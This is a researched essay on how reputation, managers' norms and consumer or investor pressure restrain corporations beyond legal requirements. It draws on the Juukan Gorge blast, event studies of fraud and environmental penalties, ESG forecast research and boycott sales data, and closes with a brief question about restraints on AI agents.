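# Reputation, social norms and consumer pressure as restraints on corporations beyond law

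## Background: lawful harm and the pressures that law does not supply

Corporations face pressures beyond the law. Customers can stop buying from a company whose conduct they dislike, investors can vote against its directors, employees can leave, and local communities can resist its next project. Managers also have their own scruples, and some industries write codes of conduct for their members. Lawyers, economists and sociologists study these pressures largely to find out how far they can substitute for regulation where it is weak or absent.

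These pressures are easiest to see when a company causes harm that the law allows. On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto, which was extending an iron ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, set off a blast that devastated two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge. The shelters were sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples, and one had evidence of human occupation going back some 46,000 years. According to the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia's *Never Again* (2020), the interim report of a parliamentary inquiry, Rio Tinto had four options for expanding the mine and chose the only one that required destroying the shelters, because it gave the best access to the ore. A state minister had consented to the destruction in 2013 under the Aboriginal Heritage Act 1972. Archaeologists later showed how important the site was, but the Act offered no way to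 reopen the decision. Hofmeister and Sandhu (2023), in *Rio Tinto and the Juukan Gorge incident*, write that "Rio broke no domestic law" and give the estimated value of the ore as $104 million.

The blast was a case of lawful harm, meaning damage to others from conduct that breaks no law in force where and when it happens. The definition includes place and date because the same act can be lawful in one state and criminal in another, and because laws change (Western Australia had begun reviewing its heritage act in 2018). The legal floor is the minimum standard of conduct that law requires and enforces, so standards that nobody enforces do not raise it. For example, Australia had endorsed the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights in 2009 but had passed no legislation to give it effect, so the declaration did not make the blast illegal.

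Three days after the blast, Rio Tinto was still citing its approvals and consents. By August its board had conceded that legal authority was not enough, and the company announced that it had fallen short of standards it set for itself "over and above its legal obligations". The board cancelled the 2020 bonuses of the chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, and two other executives, and also cut Jacques's long-term award by £1 million. ACCR, an Australian group that campaigns through shareholders, valued the penalties at A$7 million and called the board's review "little more than a public relations exercise". Many investors were also dissatisfied. Fortune (2020) reported on talks with about 75 investors and Indigenous community leaders, and on 11 September Rio Tinto announced that all three executives would leave, though they kept their remaining long-term awards. At the 2021 annual meeting,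 over 60 per cent of shareholders voted to withhold executive bonuses in a non-binding vote.

This was a reputational sanction, a loss that others impose on a firm because of what they learn about its conduct, without a court order or other legal compulsion. The loss that can be documented here fell mainly on three executives. The parliamentary committee wrote that the company had paid "a high price in reputation" but put no figure on it.

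### Who can restrain a firm, and with what

Research on why some firms do better than the law requires tends to identify the same three restraints. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) lists them as the likelihood of legal punishment, the risk of a bad reaction from others in society, and the strength of managers' own commitment to norms.

The conventional view among economically minded lawyers is that managers should maximise profit within the law, and that the legislature should prohibit or tax profitable activities that do too much harm. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, replies that no legislature could write rules well enough for this, because a rule broad enough to catch every harmful act will also catch useful ones, and a narrower rule will let some harm through. Elhauge's example is a timber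 company that could legally and profitably clear-cut its forest in a society that regards clear-cutting as irresponsible. Some bad behaviour is also a poor subject for law. *Marshalling Reputation to Minimize Problematic Business Conduct* points out that a legal duty to follow the golden rule in every business relationship would be a bad idea.

Most of the outsiders who can penalise a firm are its trading partners, meaning anyone who deals with it by choice. Customers can refuse to buy from the firm, and suppliers can refuse to sell to it. Shareholders and lenders can withhold capital, and shareholders can also vote. Employees and the graduates a firm hopes to recruit can refuse to work for it. Communities and officials can withhold the approval that a mining or paper company needs whenever it wants to expand. Journalists and campaign groups usually have nothing of their own to withhold,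 so they work by informing those who do.

A third party is someone harmed by a firm with which they have no dealings, such as a neighbour of a polluting plant. Unlike a cheated customer, who can shop elsewhere, the neighbour has to persuade somebody else to act. The PKKP fit neither description well, because they had an agreement with Rio Tinto but very little to withhold from it. The Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia found that mining companies in effect offered such agreements on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and this one barred the PKKP from raising concerns or taking legal action to protect their sites.

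Some of the best evidence on how managers see these pressures comes from paper-making. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. They describe companies as needing a legal licence from regulators, an economic one from investors and customers, and a social one from communities and the wider public. Managers at one mill feared informal sanctions from the public and the media more than legal penalties for breaking pollution rules. On average the mills released only 37 per cent of the water pollutants their permits allowed, although profits in the industry were thin and firms found it hard to win customers with greener products.

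Not all of that figure should be attributed to social pressure. Some mills built in a margin of safety to avoid breaching their permits by accident, which is an indirect effect of the law. The researchers picked three of the 14 mills for their good environmental reputations, and they acknowledge that they could not measure the intensity of social pressure on each mill. The interviews do establish that managers took such pressure seriously enough to spend money in response.

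Managers' own norms can only restrain a company if managers are free to act on them. Elhauge argues that in the United States they are. No state statute imposes a duty to maximise profit, and under the "business judgment rule" courts defer to managers' decisions because judges cannot reliably tell which would have been most profitable. Elhauge also thinks managers are better placed than scattered shareholders to feel social disapproval, because a small shareholder rarely knows what the company is doing and nobody blames them for it. Takeovers can limit this freedom. If a timber company leaves valuable trees standing, a rival that would cut them down can offer shareholders more than the current share price. Elhauge acknowledges that the argument also assumes society's norms encourage good conduct.

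### The firm's choice as an inequality

These restraints can be put together in one line. A firm that weighs costs against benefits will hold back from harmful conduct when

G < pF + qR + M

Here G is the gain from the conduct. The legal term, pF, is the probability of a legal penalty multiplied by its size. The reputational term, qR, is the probability that outsiders learn of the conduct and react, multiplied by what their reaction would cost the firm. M is the managers' reluctance, measured as the profit they would give up to avoid the conduct.

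A hypothetical factory could save $100 million by illegally releasing waste into a river. Its managers see a 50 per cent chance of a $120 million penalty, an expected loss of $60 million. They also see a 30 per cent chance of a public reaction that would cost $100 million, which adds an expected loss of $30 million. Finally, they would give up $15 million to avoid doing something they think is wrong. The total of $105 million exceeds the saving, so they do not release the waste.

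If the same factory were in a country with no rule against the release, the legal term would be zero and only the other two terms could deter the firm. Together they come to $45 million, less than half of the gain, so the firm would go ahead. For reputation to make up the difference, the public reaction would have to cost the firm more than $283 million instead of $100 million at the same odds, or the chance of a reaction would have to rise from 30 per cent to above 85 per cent.

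The example treats the terms as independent, but they probably are not. Removing the law may also remove the prosecution through which the public would have learned what happened, which lowers q. It may also lower M if managers assume that a permitted act is morally acceptable. Managers may not make this calculation at all. Hofmeister and Sandhu note that Rio Tinto's chief executive did not know about the blast until shortly before it happened, and that important new information about the shelters reached the relevant leadership team only days ahead. Three people later lost their jobs because of outsiders' anger, but a potential loss can deter decision-makers only if they foresee it.

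### What an event study measures

To put a number on R, researchers often turn to the stock market. An event study estimates the effect of news from how far a share price departs from its expected path. The researcher first takes a period before the news and works out how the share normally moves with the market as a whole. That relationship gives an expected return for each day around the event, and the difference between the actual and the expected return is the abnormal return:

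abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The numbers a and b come from the earlier period. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2, so that the share usually rises 1.2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. On the day bad news breaks, the market rises 1 per cent and the share falls 0.8 per cent. The abnormal return is −2 percentage points, which for a company worth $50 billion is a loss of $1 billion. Researchers add up the daily abnormal returns over several days and average the totals across many events, because any one company's shares also move for unrelated reasons.

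Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky (2020) applied the method to the murder of activists in connection with mining. Using 20 years of cases, they found that companies named in coverage of the killings suffered large negative abnormal returns. Monash University's *Stock market holds mining companies to account for human rights violations* reports no abnormal movement in the days before a killing, which suggests that the shares were not already falling for some other reason. There was little movement on the day itself, then a drop of about 0.7 percentage points the day after, which was only borderline significant. The steep fall came between the fifth day and the tenth. Such news may take that long to spread, though a longer window also gives unrelated news more time to affect the share price.

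A share price is a forecast of the money a company will make, so a fall like this doesn't show that investors disapprove of the company's conduct. They may sell because they expect fines, compensation claims, lost customers or a refused permit, only some of which are reputational losses, or because the company will have to give up a profitable practice. Researchers who want to measure the reputational part have to subtract the rest. The forecast can also be wrong. Shareholders bear the loss, so a manager can escape it, and a manager can also lose a job over conduct that barely moved the price.

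### Why evidence about illegal conduct transfers only partly

Much of the research on lost reputation concerns companies that broke the law or were accused of it, and some of it has found losses well above the fines. There are several reasons to be careful about applying those results to lawful harm.

Legal proceedings supply information, because investigations and lawsuits bring out documents and testimony that outsiders could not get by themselves. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), a Columbia Law School site, argued that opponents of legal intervention underestimate how much it helps the market discipline companies, and that the public learns too little when regulators let defendants settle without admitting or denying the allegations. Lawful harm seldom leads to a court case or a public inquiry. Juukan Gorge was unusual because Parliament held an inquiry, which had taken 142 submissions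 and held 11 public hearings by the time of its interim report.

A conviction may also damage a company's reputation beyond the harm done by the facts of the case. Alexander and Arlen's *Does Conviction Matter?* examines the criticism that American prosecutors reduce this damage when they accept a deferred prosecution agreement, which spares the company a guilty plea. If customers and investors react to the word "guilty", a company that has broken no law avoids that part of the loss. If they react to the facts instead, evidence from illegal conduct applies much better to lawful harm. Without a verdict, a company can also more easily dispute that it did anything wrong, for example by pointing out that it had all the required permits.

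Pressure on a company may also depend on who was hurt. Customers who learn that a company has been cheating customers have a selfish reason to leave, and they will do it without a campaign. When the damage falls on third parties, customers who leave give up a product they like for the sake of strangers, and each can hope that others will do so instead. Findings from consumer fraud may therefore overstate the reaction to lawful pollution. The mining study by Kreitmeir and colleagues suggests the difference is less sharp, since markets reacted to violence against people who were mostly not the companies' customers or investors. But the violence in that study involved murder, which is a crime everywhere, so markets may react much less to harm from blasting that a permit allows.

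The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a person or organisation. Even law-following AI, designed to refuse illegal orders, would by that design meet only the legal minimum. If such agents act in large numbers, will anything like reputation or a manager's reluctance restrain the lawful harm they do, or will the law be the only restraint?

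## What lost reputation costs a firm, compared with fines

### Why being trusted is worth money

A firm that deceives its customers makes more money now and less later. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, used this trade-off to work out when a firm would deliver the quality it had promised even if no court could make it. Their model leaves out two of the three restraints in the inequality above by assuming that contracts are unenforceable and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. It also assumes that customers share everything they know at no cost, so if a firm cheats one of them, all of them know by the next period and stop trusting its promises of high quality.

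Even with customers this well informed, a firm may cheat. When competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, an honest firm earns nothing beyond what it could earn elsewhere, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler conclude that a firm will keep its promises only if the price is far enough above the costs it could recover by leaving the business. Let H be the extra profit that the firm earns each year because customers trust it, G the one-time profit from cheating, and r the interest rate at which it discounts future money. The firm stays honest when

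H / r > G / (1 + r)

The left side is the value today of receiving H every year for ever. The right side is the profit from cheating, discounted by one year because in the model it arrives at the end of the first period. A paint maker, for example, might earn an extra $1 million a year because customers believe its paint will last. At an interest rate of 5 per cent that trust is worth $20 million, and the firm will resist any deception that brings in less than $21 million. At 10 per cent the trust is worth only $10 million, and a deception worth $12 million becomes tempting. A firm close to bankruptcy is also more tempted to cheat, because it doesn't expect to collect H for many more years.

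The idea goes back at least to 1776, when Adam Smith, whom Klein and Leffler quote, observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workmen of equal skill because people had to trust them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler add that a firm can reassure customers by investing in things that would be worthless without its good name, such as advertising for its brand, because customers can see what the firm stands to lose.

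The model depends on demanding assumptions. Customers must know which firm made the product, and the firm must be unable to abandon a name with a bad record and start again under a new one. If news of a deception spreads slowly, or if new customers who have not heard of it keep arriving, cheating is more profitable and the price must be higher to prevent it.

Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington who has co-written much of the research on lost reputation, defines a firm's reputation as the present value of this kind of trust. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because by this definition a company that the public dislikes has lost no reputation unless someone starts dealing with it on different terms.

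### Measuring the loss by subtraction

Company accounts do not list the value of being trusted, so researchers estimate the damage by elimination. They use an event study to find how much market value a firm lost when news of its misconduct came out, subtract every part of the loss that has another explanation, and attribute the remainder to reputation:

reputational loss = total share loss − reversed price inflation − legal penalties

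The second term matters when a firm has lied about its finances. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, give the example of a firm with $100 of assets on its books, in an industry where investors pay 1.5 times book value. Its shares should be worth $150. If managers overstate the assets by $10, investors will pay $165. When the truth comes out, $15 of the fall in share value only corrects the inflated price, and the firm would lose that amount even if everyone still trusted it.

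Suppose the price in this example falls from $165 to $105 when the truth comes out, a loss of $60. Reversed inflation accounts for $15 of that, or 25 per cent. If legal penalties cost the firm another $5, about 8 per cent, the remaining $40, or 67 per cent, is the estimate of lost reputation.

### Accounting fraud and the British fines

Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined all 585 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002. In most of these cases the firm paid neither a fine nor a settlement. Regulators fined only 47 firms, and half of those fines were below $0.9 million.

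Shareholders lost much more, a total of $152.5 billion across the 384 firms with enough data to break down the loss. The correction of the firms' inflated values accounted for 24.5 per cent of this, and legal penalties, including settlements of shareholders' lawsuits, for 8.8 per cent. The remaining 66.6 per cent, or $101.5 billion, came from damaged reputation and was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damaged reputation.

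These figures are totals, so the largest companies dominate them. The average loss per firm was $397 million, but the median was only $21 million. Firms that rely heavily on trust, such as those that spent money on research or had large intangible assets, tended to lose a larger share of their value through damaged reputation. Klein and Leffler's model would predict this for businesses whose promises are hard to write into a contract.

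A weakness of the American data is that bad news comes out in pieces. A company may first admit to an accounting problem, then disclose an investigation, then face charges and finally settle, a process that took more than four years on average. Karpoff and colleagues added up the share-price movements on all the relevant days they could identify. But news can leak between those days, and some of the movement on them may have other causes.

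Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied Britain, where reputational losses were easier to isolate. Until about 2011, the Financial Services Authority, then the country's financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation quiet until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty on the same day. Shareholders' lawsuits were almost unknown, so investors did not have to estimate their cost as well. Of the 341 press statements the researchers collected, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was missing or something else might have moved the shares, which left 40.

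Over the three days around the announcement, the shares of these 40 firms fell by an average of 1.68 per cent more than the market's movement would predict. Fines accounted for 0.15 per cent of the firms' value and compensation for 0.12 per cent, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41 per cent. Armour and colleagues describe this loss as nearly nine times the size of the fines, but it was about five times the fines and compensation combined.

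A high ratio can also come from a low fine. *The Times* complained in 2009 that City firms treated fines as a "footling expense", and penalties averaging 0.15 per cent of a firm's value support that complaint. Most shareholders would hardly notice even a loss nine times that size in an ordinary week of trading. The American firms lost 38 per cent of their value on average, but they were in the sample because regulators had pursued them for false accounts, which are among the worst things an investor can learn about a company. Armour and colleagues mention that Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses in a larger sample of corporate lawsuits, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

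### When the victims are not customers or investors

The British study also sorted its cases by victim. In 26 cases, the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products or by telling shareholders important news late. In the other 14, the victims were third parties. These firms had weak controls against money laundering, traded to move a market price, or failed to report transactions in other companies' shares.

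| Average, as a percentage of the firm's value | Customers or investors hurt | Third parties hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Change left over, attributed to reputation | −2.31 | +0.43 |

The firms that harmed third parties paid larger fines relative to their value, but their shares did not fall, and the small rise was not statistically significant. Firms that harmed customers or investors suffered a reputational loss of roughly 7.5 times their fines and compensation combined. That is very close to the American ratio for accounting fraud, although the two studies calculate their averages differently.

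Fourteen cases is a small sample, and some of these offences had no identifiable victim. Few people would boycott a bank over an unreported share transaction. Pollution is a better test, because the people it harms are easier to identify and often angry.

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) examines 283 cases from 1980 to 1991 in which listed companies were investigated for environmental violations, accused of them or settled charges. Shares fell by an average of 1.58 per cent when the first press report contained an allegation, and by 1.92 per cent when it reported a charge or a lawsuit. Firms that had to pay fines and damages paid an average of $9.4 million, and those that had to pay for clean-up and compliance paid an average of $60 million. On average, these legal costs were large enough to explain the fall in share value,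 which left almost nothing to attribute to reputation.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005), the later published study, reached the same conclusion. It also found that firms with larger legal penalties suffered larger share losses, as one would expect if investors were mainly estimating what the firm would have to pay. In the British cases, the reputational loss had no clear relationship to the size of the payment.

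Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and confirmed the original result. For more recent violations, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational loss on average. Legal penalties, the main financial deterrent for polluters, had risen in dollars but fallen as a proportion of the firms' market value, and there was no sign of reputation making up the difference. An average can hide a few companies that lost a great deal, so these studies do not rule out reputational damage in notorious cases.

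The usual explanation for this pattern is that trading partners protect themselves, as a lender does by charging more interest to a company that has falsified its accounts. Karpoff and colleagues contrast this with an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they buy nothing from the company, so they have no business to withdraw. Its customers could buy elsewhere, but they have little reason to, because the dumping has not made the electroplating any worse.

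Harm to third parties could still hurt the firm. The same researchers mention that a waste incineration company with a bad record may find it more expensive to site its next plant, and that customers of a company that has falsified its pollution records may wonder what else is false. The pulp mill managers in the previous section worried about their neighbours for similar reasons. Event studies may miss some of this pressure because it prevents violations. If the companies with the most to fear from local anger take the most care, a sample of violators will contain too many companies with little to fear.

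This pattern affects how heavily the law should punish firms. In the standard economic theory of penalties, a firm's expected total loss should equal the harm it does to society. Fines for a fraudulent firm can therefore be lower if customers and lenders already impose a large part of that loss, while a polluter's fine has to make up nearly all of it if nobody else penalises the firm. Karpoff and colleagues note that the US Sentencing Commission left environmental crimes out of its 1991 guidelines for punishing organisations, and that almost all the proposals it later considered would have set higher fines for them than for other business crimes. They argue that this makes sense only if reputational penalties for environmental crimes are fairly small.

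### What else the remainder may contain

Subtraction has an obvious drawback. Anything that the researcher fails to measure separately ends up in the reputational loss.

In the accounting fraud study, Karpoff, Lee and Martin deliberately count the time managers spend on an investigation, and the cost of new monitoring and controls, as part of the reputational loss. A firm could incur these costs without losing a single customer. Their figure for reputational loss also includes legal defence costs, because they had no data on them. They calculate that even if firms had spent as much on lawyers as on all fines and settlements combined, reputation would still account for more than half of the total loss.

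The method also assumes that investors, on average, correctly predicted the legal penalties. If they expected much larger fines than the courts imposed, the method would count the difference as lost reputation. The British data largely avoid this problem because investors learned of the offence and the size of the penalty at the same time.

A harder problem is that bad news about a firm's conduct is often also bad news about its business. Managers may falsify accounts because sales are already falling, and investors who discover the fraud will expect less of the company as well as trust it less. To check whether failing companies explained the result, Karpoff, Lee and Martin analysed the 194 firms that survived the enforcement process separately. Lost reputation made up an even larger share of these firms' losses, about 73 per cent. This suggests that bankruptcies did not drive the result,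 but a surviving firm can still have weaker prospects than its accounts had suggested.

Some of the measured reputational loss may also be forgone profit from the misconduct itself. A bank that stops selling unsuitable products will earn less, even if none of its customers hear about the case. Armour and colleagues tested for this by comparing offences that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with offences that had not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential data. They found no significant difference in reputational loss and concluded that forgone profits did not explain their results. But the comparison included only 25 cases, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

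Some of the errors may understate the reputational loss. About half of the 384 American firms failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the researchers could not observe how later announcements would have affected their shares. The estimate of reversed inflation is also on the high side, because the researchers used each firm's largest asset write-off in any year of the enforcement period, and companies write off assets for many reasons unrelated to fraud.

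The pollution studies help test some of these doubts, because polluters also hire lawyers, lose managers' time to investigations and install new controls. If such costs made up most of the remainder in fraud cases, pollution cases should also show a large remainder, but they do not. The comparison cannot show how much of the loss after accounting fraud comes from investors discovering a weaker business, because a chemical spill usually reveals much less about a company's sales than accounting fraud does.

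### Forecasts after environmental and social news

Krüger, Derrien and colleagues (2025), in *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value*, found that stock analysts cut their earnings forecasts after negative news about a firm's environmental, social or governance (ESG) conduct, largely because they expected lower sales rather than higher costs. If customers cared only about protecting themselves, news that a firm had harmed strangers should raise its costs, through fines and clean-up, but not reduce its sales.

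The sample is far bigger than those in the studies of violations. The working paper that preceded the article (Derrien, Krueger and colleagues, 2022) covers 76,541 incidents at 8,054 firms in 45 countries or regions. They come from RepRisk, a data provider that searches public documents in 20 languages for issues such as pollution, child labour, corruption and executive pay. For each month, the researchers compared analysts' average forecasts before and after any new incidents, at horizons from one quarter to three years. They examined sales and profit-margin forecasts separately to see which had changed.

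Co-author Yao reports in a summary of the article that analysts reacted more strongly to social news, such as reports about labour practices or relations with local communities, than to other kinds. They also made larger cuts for firms with several incidents than for firms with one, and for industries that sell to consumers than for those that sell to other businesses. According to the working paper, the effect was also stronger for smaller firms. The comparison between types of news is approximate because about half of the incidents belong to more than one of the three ESG categories.

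After ESG news, analysts also lowered all their forecasts, from short-term to three-year, by about the same proportion, which suggests they expected some of the lost business never to return. After other kinds of bad corporate news, such as a reorganisation or an executive's departure, they lowered their short-term forecasts most and their three-year forecasts less. Sales and earnings did fall after the ESG news. Yao also reports that analysts who cut their forecasts made smaller errors than those who left them alone. In the 2022 version, however, a similar difference between more and less ESG-sensitive analysts was statistically significant only in Europe.

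Lower earnings forecasts were enough to explain most of the fall in share prices. The discount rate, the return investors demand for holding a share, should rise if many investors refuse to own it, but the researchers found no significant change.

This counts against the view that third parties have no way to hurt a firm, but it doesn't refute it. Some ESG news, such as news of corruption, can involve harm to the firm's own shareholders. Sales can also fall without any customer disapproving, as when protesters blockade a mine and it sells less ore. The larger forecast cuts in consumer industries do suggest that analysts had customers in mind, but a forecast is still an expert's opinion about what customers will do. The next section looks at retail sales data, which record what customers bought.

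The ESG study's results may differ from those of the pollution studies partly because of sample size. A study of 283 violations can detect a large reputational loss but will probably miss a small one, while the ESG study uses more than 2.6 million observations of earnings forecasts and can detect very slight changes. The pollution studies also leave out labour practices and community relations, the kind of news analysts reacted to most. Both sets of results would make sense if customers react strongly when a firm has cheated them and only mildly when it has harmed someone else.

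Share prices may also be a poor guide to a particular firm's losses. *The Impact of ESG Disasters on Green and Brown Firms* (Yun, 2024) found that after an ESG incident, investors and analysts reacted less severely to firms with good ESG ratings than to firms with poor ones, but earnings later fell about as much for both. A good reputation therefore seems to give a firm some protection in the stock market but not with its customers, so an event study would understate its loss.

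The studies of fraud and pollution compare lost reputation with fines, so they leave out lawful harm, which carries no penalty. The ESG data also cover matters that are often legal, such as high executive pay. In the older studies, when companies polluted illegally, their shares fell by about as much as the law made them pay. This suggests that their shares would hardly move if the pollution were lawful and they had nothing to pay.

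## Boycotts and what shoppers do after bad news

Customers can stop buying from a company whether or not it has broken the law, so in principle a boycott can restrain lawful harm as well as crime. But a boycott reduces sales only if customers hear about the harm, connect it with a brand they buy, care about it and have something else to buy. They must then switch, even though one person's shopping makes no difference to a large company, and not switch back once the story has left the news.

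Some customers drop out at each step between hearing bad news about a brand and switching to another. Suppose that 40 per cent of a brand's customers hear the news, 40 per cent of those care, half of those who care can find a good substitute, and half of those switch. The brand loses only 4 per cent of its customers. If half of them return within two months, the lasting loss is 2 per cent.

Shoppers can find it hard even to learn of bad news about a company. Hans Christensen and colleagues write in *On Corporate Social Issues* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) that shoppers depend largely on the media for such news, and that thousands of cases come to light each year. Shoppers may also not know which company makes a product. Meier, Servaes and colleagues note in *Do Consumers Care About ESG?* (2023) that phone apps can now scan a barcode and rate the manufacturer. They add that the average shopper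 doesn't need to know or care, because a determined minority can be enough to affect sales.

### The free-rider problem and the trouble with surveys

Boycotts have a free-rider problem. If a boycott succeeds, everyone who wanted the company to change benefits, including those who kept buying, so each shopper has a reason to leave the sacrifice to others.

Suppose a company has a million customers, and each would pay $200 to see it change its behavior. Switching to another brand would cost each of them $10 in money and inconvenience. If they all switched and the company gave in, together they would have spent $10 million on something worth $200 million to them. But a single shopper might have only a one in 100,000 chance of tipping the company's decision. The expected benefit to that shopper is a fifth of a cent, far less than the $10 cost, so nobody switches if every customer reasons this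 way.

People can have other reasons to switch. They may not want their money to go to the company, or they may want their friends to see that they have stopped buying. Let t be the chance of tipping the decision, V the value the shopper puts on the change, W the value of these personal reasons, and C the cost of switching. The shopper will switch if

tV + W > C

With a large company, t is close to zero, so most people's decision depends on whether W is greater than C. Boycotts should therefore spread more easily when a close substitute makes C small, or when other people can see which brand someone uses, which raises W. A shopper who gave full weight to the suffering of strangers would be an exception, because a one in 100,000 chance of preventing $50 million of harm is worth $500, far more than the inconvenience of changing shampoo.

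Surveys make switching look easier than it is. The question usually tells respondents what they need to know, and they can say yes without giving anything up while still feeling like responsible shoppers. In a 2020 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, cited by Meier and colleagues, 42 per cent of consumers said that environmental or social factors had influenced what they bought, and another 37 per cent said these factors might do so in future.

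### What the sales records show

Shops record the barcodes they scan, so researchers can compare these answers with what people buy. *How Does ESG Shape Consumption?* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found some of the largest effects among studies of bad news. It used a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 American households that scan their own shopping at home. The data cover almost 150 million purchases and more than 1,600 scandals between 2008 and 2019, according to Chicago Booth's *Scandals Reveal How Much Consumers Really Care about ESG*.

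For each scandal, Houston and colleagues looked at households that had been buying the affected product and compared those purchases with the same households' purchases from companies without a scandal, in the same category and at a price within 20 per cent. After the news, purchases of the affected product fell by 5 to 10 per cent relative to the alternatives and stayed down for at least six months. Prices also fell, a month or two after purchases did, which suggests that shoppers had lost interest, not that the product was in short supply. They also excluded scandals about faulty products, so the result does not simply reflect customers protecting themselves.

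Christensen and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They matched 2,439 severe social incidents from 2012 to 2019 with weekly brand sales at about 50,000 American shops, and saw no consistent change. The only clear fall in sales was 5.8 per cent a week over four weeks, for the 76 incidents with strongly negative and unusually heavy media coverage.

*Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News?* (Dube, Lee and Wang, 2026) covered more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020 and found no significant change on average in visits to retailers after negative ESG news. Visits did fall when national or global media covered the story. They also fell in counties where people were richer, better educated and more concerned about ESG issues, but that effect was modest at most and disappeared within six weeks. The change in visits often amounted to less than one a day, according to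 the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness* (2026). *Consumers' Reactions to Corporate ESG Performance*, by Duan, Li and Michaely, did find an average fall in store visits, but it was only about 1.2 per cent in the month after an incident.

The latest draft of Meier and colleagues' study (November 2025) is closer to Houston's result. They followed monthly sales of 73,013 products from 132 listed companies and found that sales fell after negative environmental or social news but not before it. Fewer shops sold the affected products, and the remaining shops sold less of them.

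The studies disagree partly because they sampled different companies. Meier and colleagues point out that the average firm in the Christensen sample is small, private and based outside the United States, so shoppers may never have connected it with the products they saw in stores. Their own sample consists mainly of large American companies, whose troubles the public is more likely to hear about.

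Switching also takes more effort in some cases than in others. Replacing one brand of cereal with another takes a few seconds, while avoiding a supermarket may mean a longer drive and an unfamiliar shop. Studies of store visits are therefore likely to find weaker reactions than studies of individual products.

The studies also count different people. Houston and colleagues' household comparison includes only products the household had bought in the six months before the scandal. This works well for measuring how existing customers react, but it misses people who start buying because of the controversy. A count of store visits includes these new customers. In the least ESG-conscious counties, visits rose after negative ESG news, and Dube and colleagues conclude that these increases offset the falls elsewhere.

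Comparing rival products can also exaggerate a loss. If a household that bought 100 units of each of two brands moves four units from one to the other, sales of the first brand fall by 4 per cent but the gap between the two grows to eight units. However, Houston and colleagues also compared total sales of the affected products with those of unrelated products and still found a fall of 9 per cent, so neither double counting nor missing newcomers is likely to explain the whole result.

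The disagreement matters to a company deciding whether a harmful practice is worth the risk. A 5.8 per cent fall in sales for four weeks is less than 0.5 per cent of a year's sales, while a fall of 5 to 10 per cent for six months is 2.5 to 5 per cent, which could wipe out the profit from many cost-cutting measures. The larger estimate is plausible for big consumer brands, but a lesser-known company has little reason to expect any loss unless the story becomes national news.

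A company's environmental and social record may also affect its sales when there is no scandal. Meier and colleagues found that when a company's environmental and social rating rose by a typical amount for that company, its sales of a given type of product in a given county were about 5.8 per cent higher the next year. The link was stronger in richer and more Democratic counties, and for companies that advertised more. Most shoppers never see these ratings, so they may learn of a company's good conduct through advertising. The researchers controlled for many other influences but could not rule out that some unobserved change in the company raised both its rating and its sales.

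### How boycotts win without moving sales

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, has studied why campaigns that barely affect revenue can still change a company's behaviour. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King says sales hold up because people shop out of habit, even when they publicly denounce a company, and because the boycotters may not be its customers. Few activists from the animal rights group PETA, for example, would have been buying fried chicken before a boycott of KFC.

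Companies nevertheless give in fairly often. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In May 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed an African American man with a gold Toyota logo set into a tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35 per cent more with minority businesses, though the boycott was unlikely to have hurt car sales much by then.

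King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) used newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 to work out which companies concede. Boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation had already suffered and its sales had been falling. Sales therefore matter, but partly because of how weak they were before the boycott began. Campaigners may be more likely to win a concession from a company already in trouble than from the worst offender.

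Investors may also react to the publicity. King and the sociologist Sarah Soule examined 342 protests against listed companies that *The New York Times* covered between 1962 and 1990. According to BYU, the university where King then worked, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.0 per cent relative to their expected path, or 0.4 per cent when protests that coincided with other important company news were excluded.

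Each additional paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further fall of about a tenth of a percentage point. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott had a measurable effect. King thinks this is because investors were responding to new information about the company rather than to an immediate threat to its revenue. But editors give more space to more serious disputes, so an article's length may partly reflect how much trouble the company was in.

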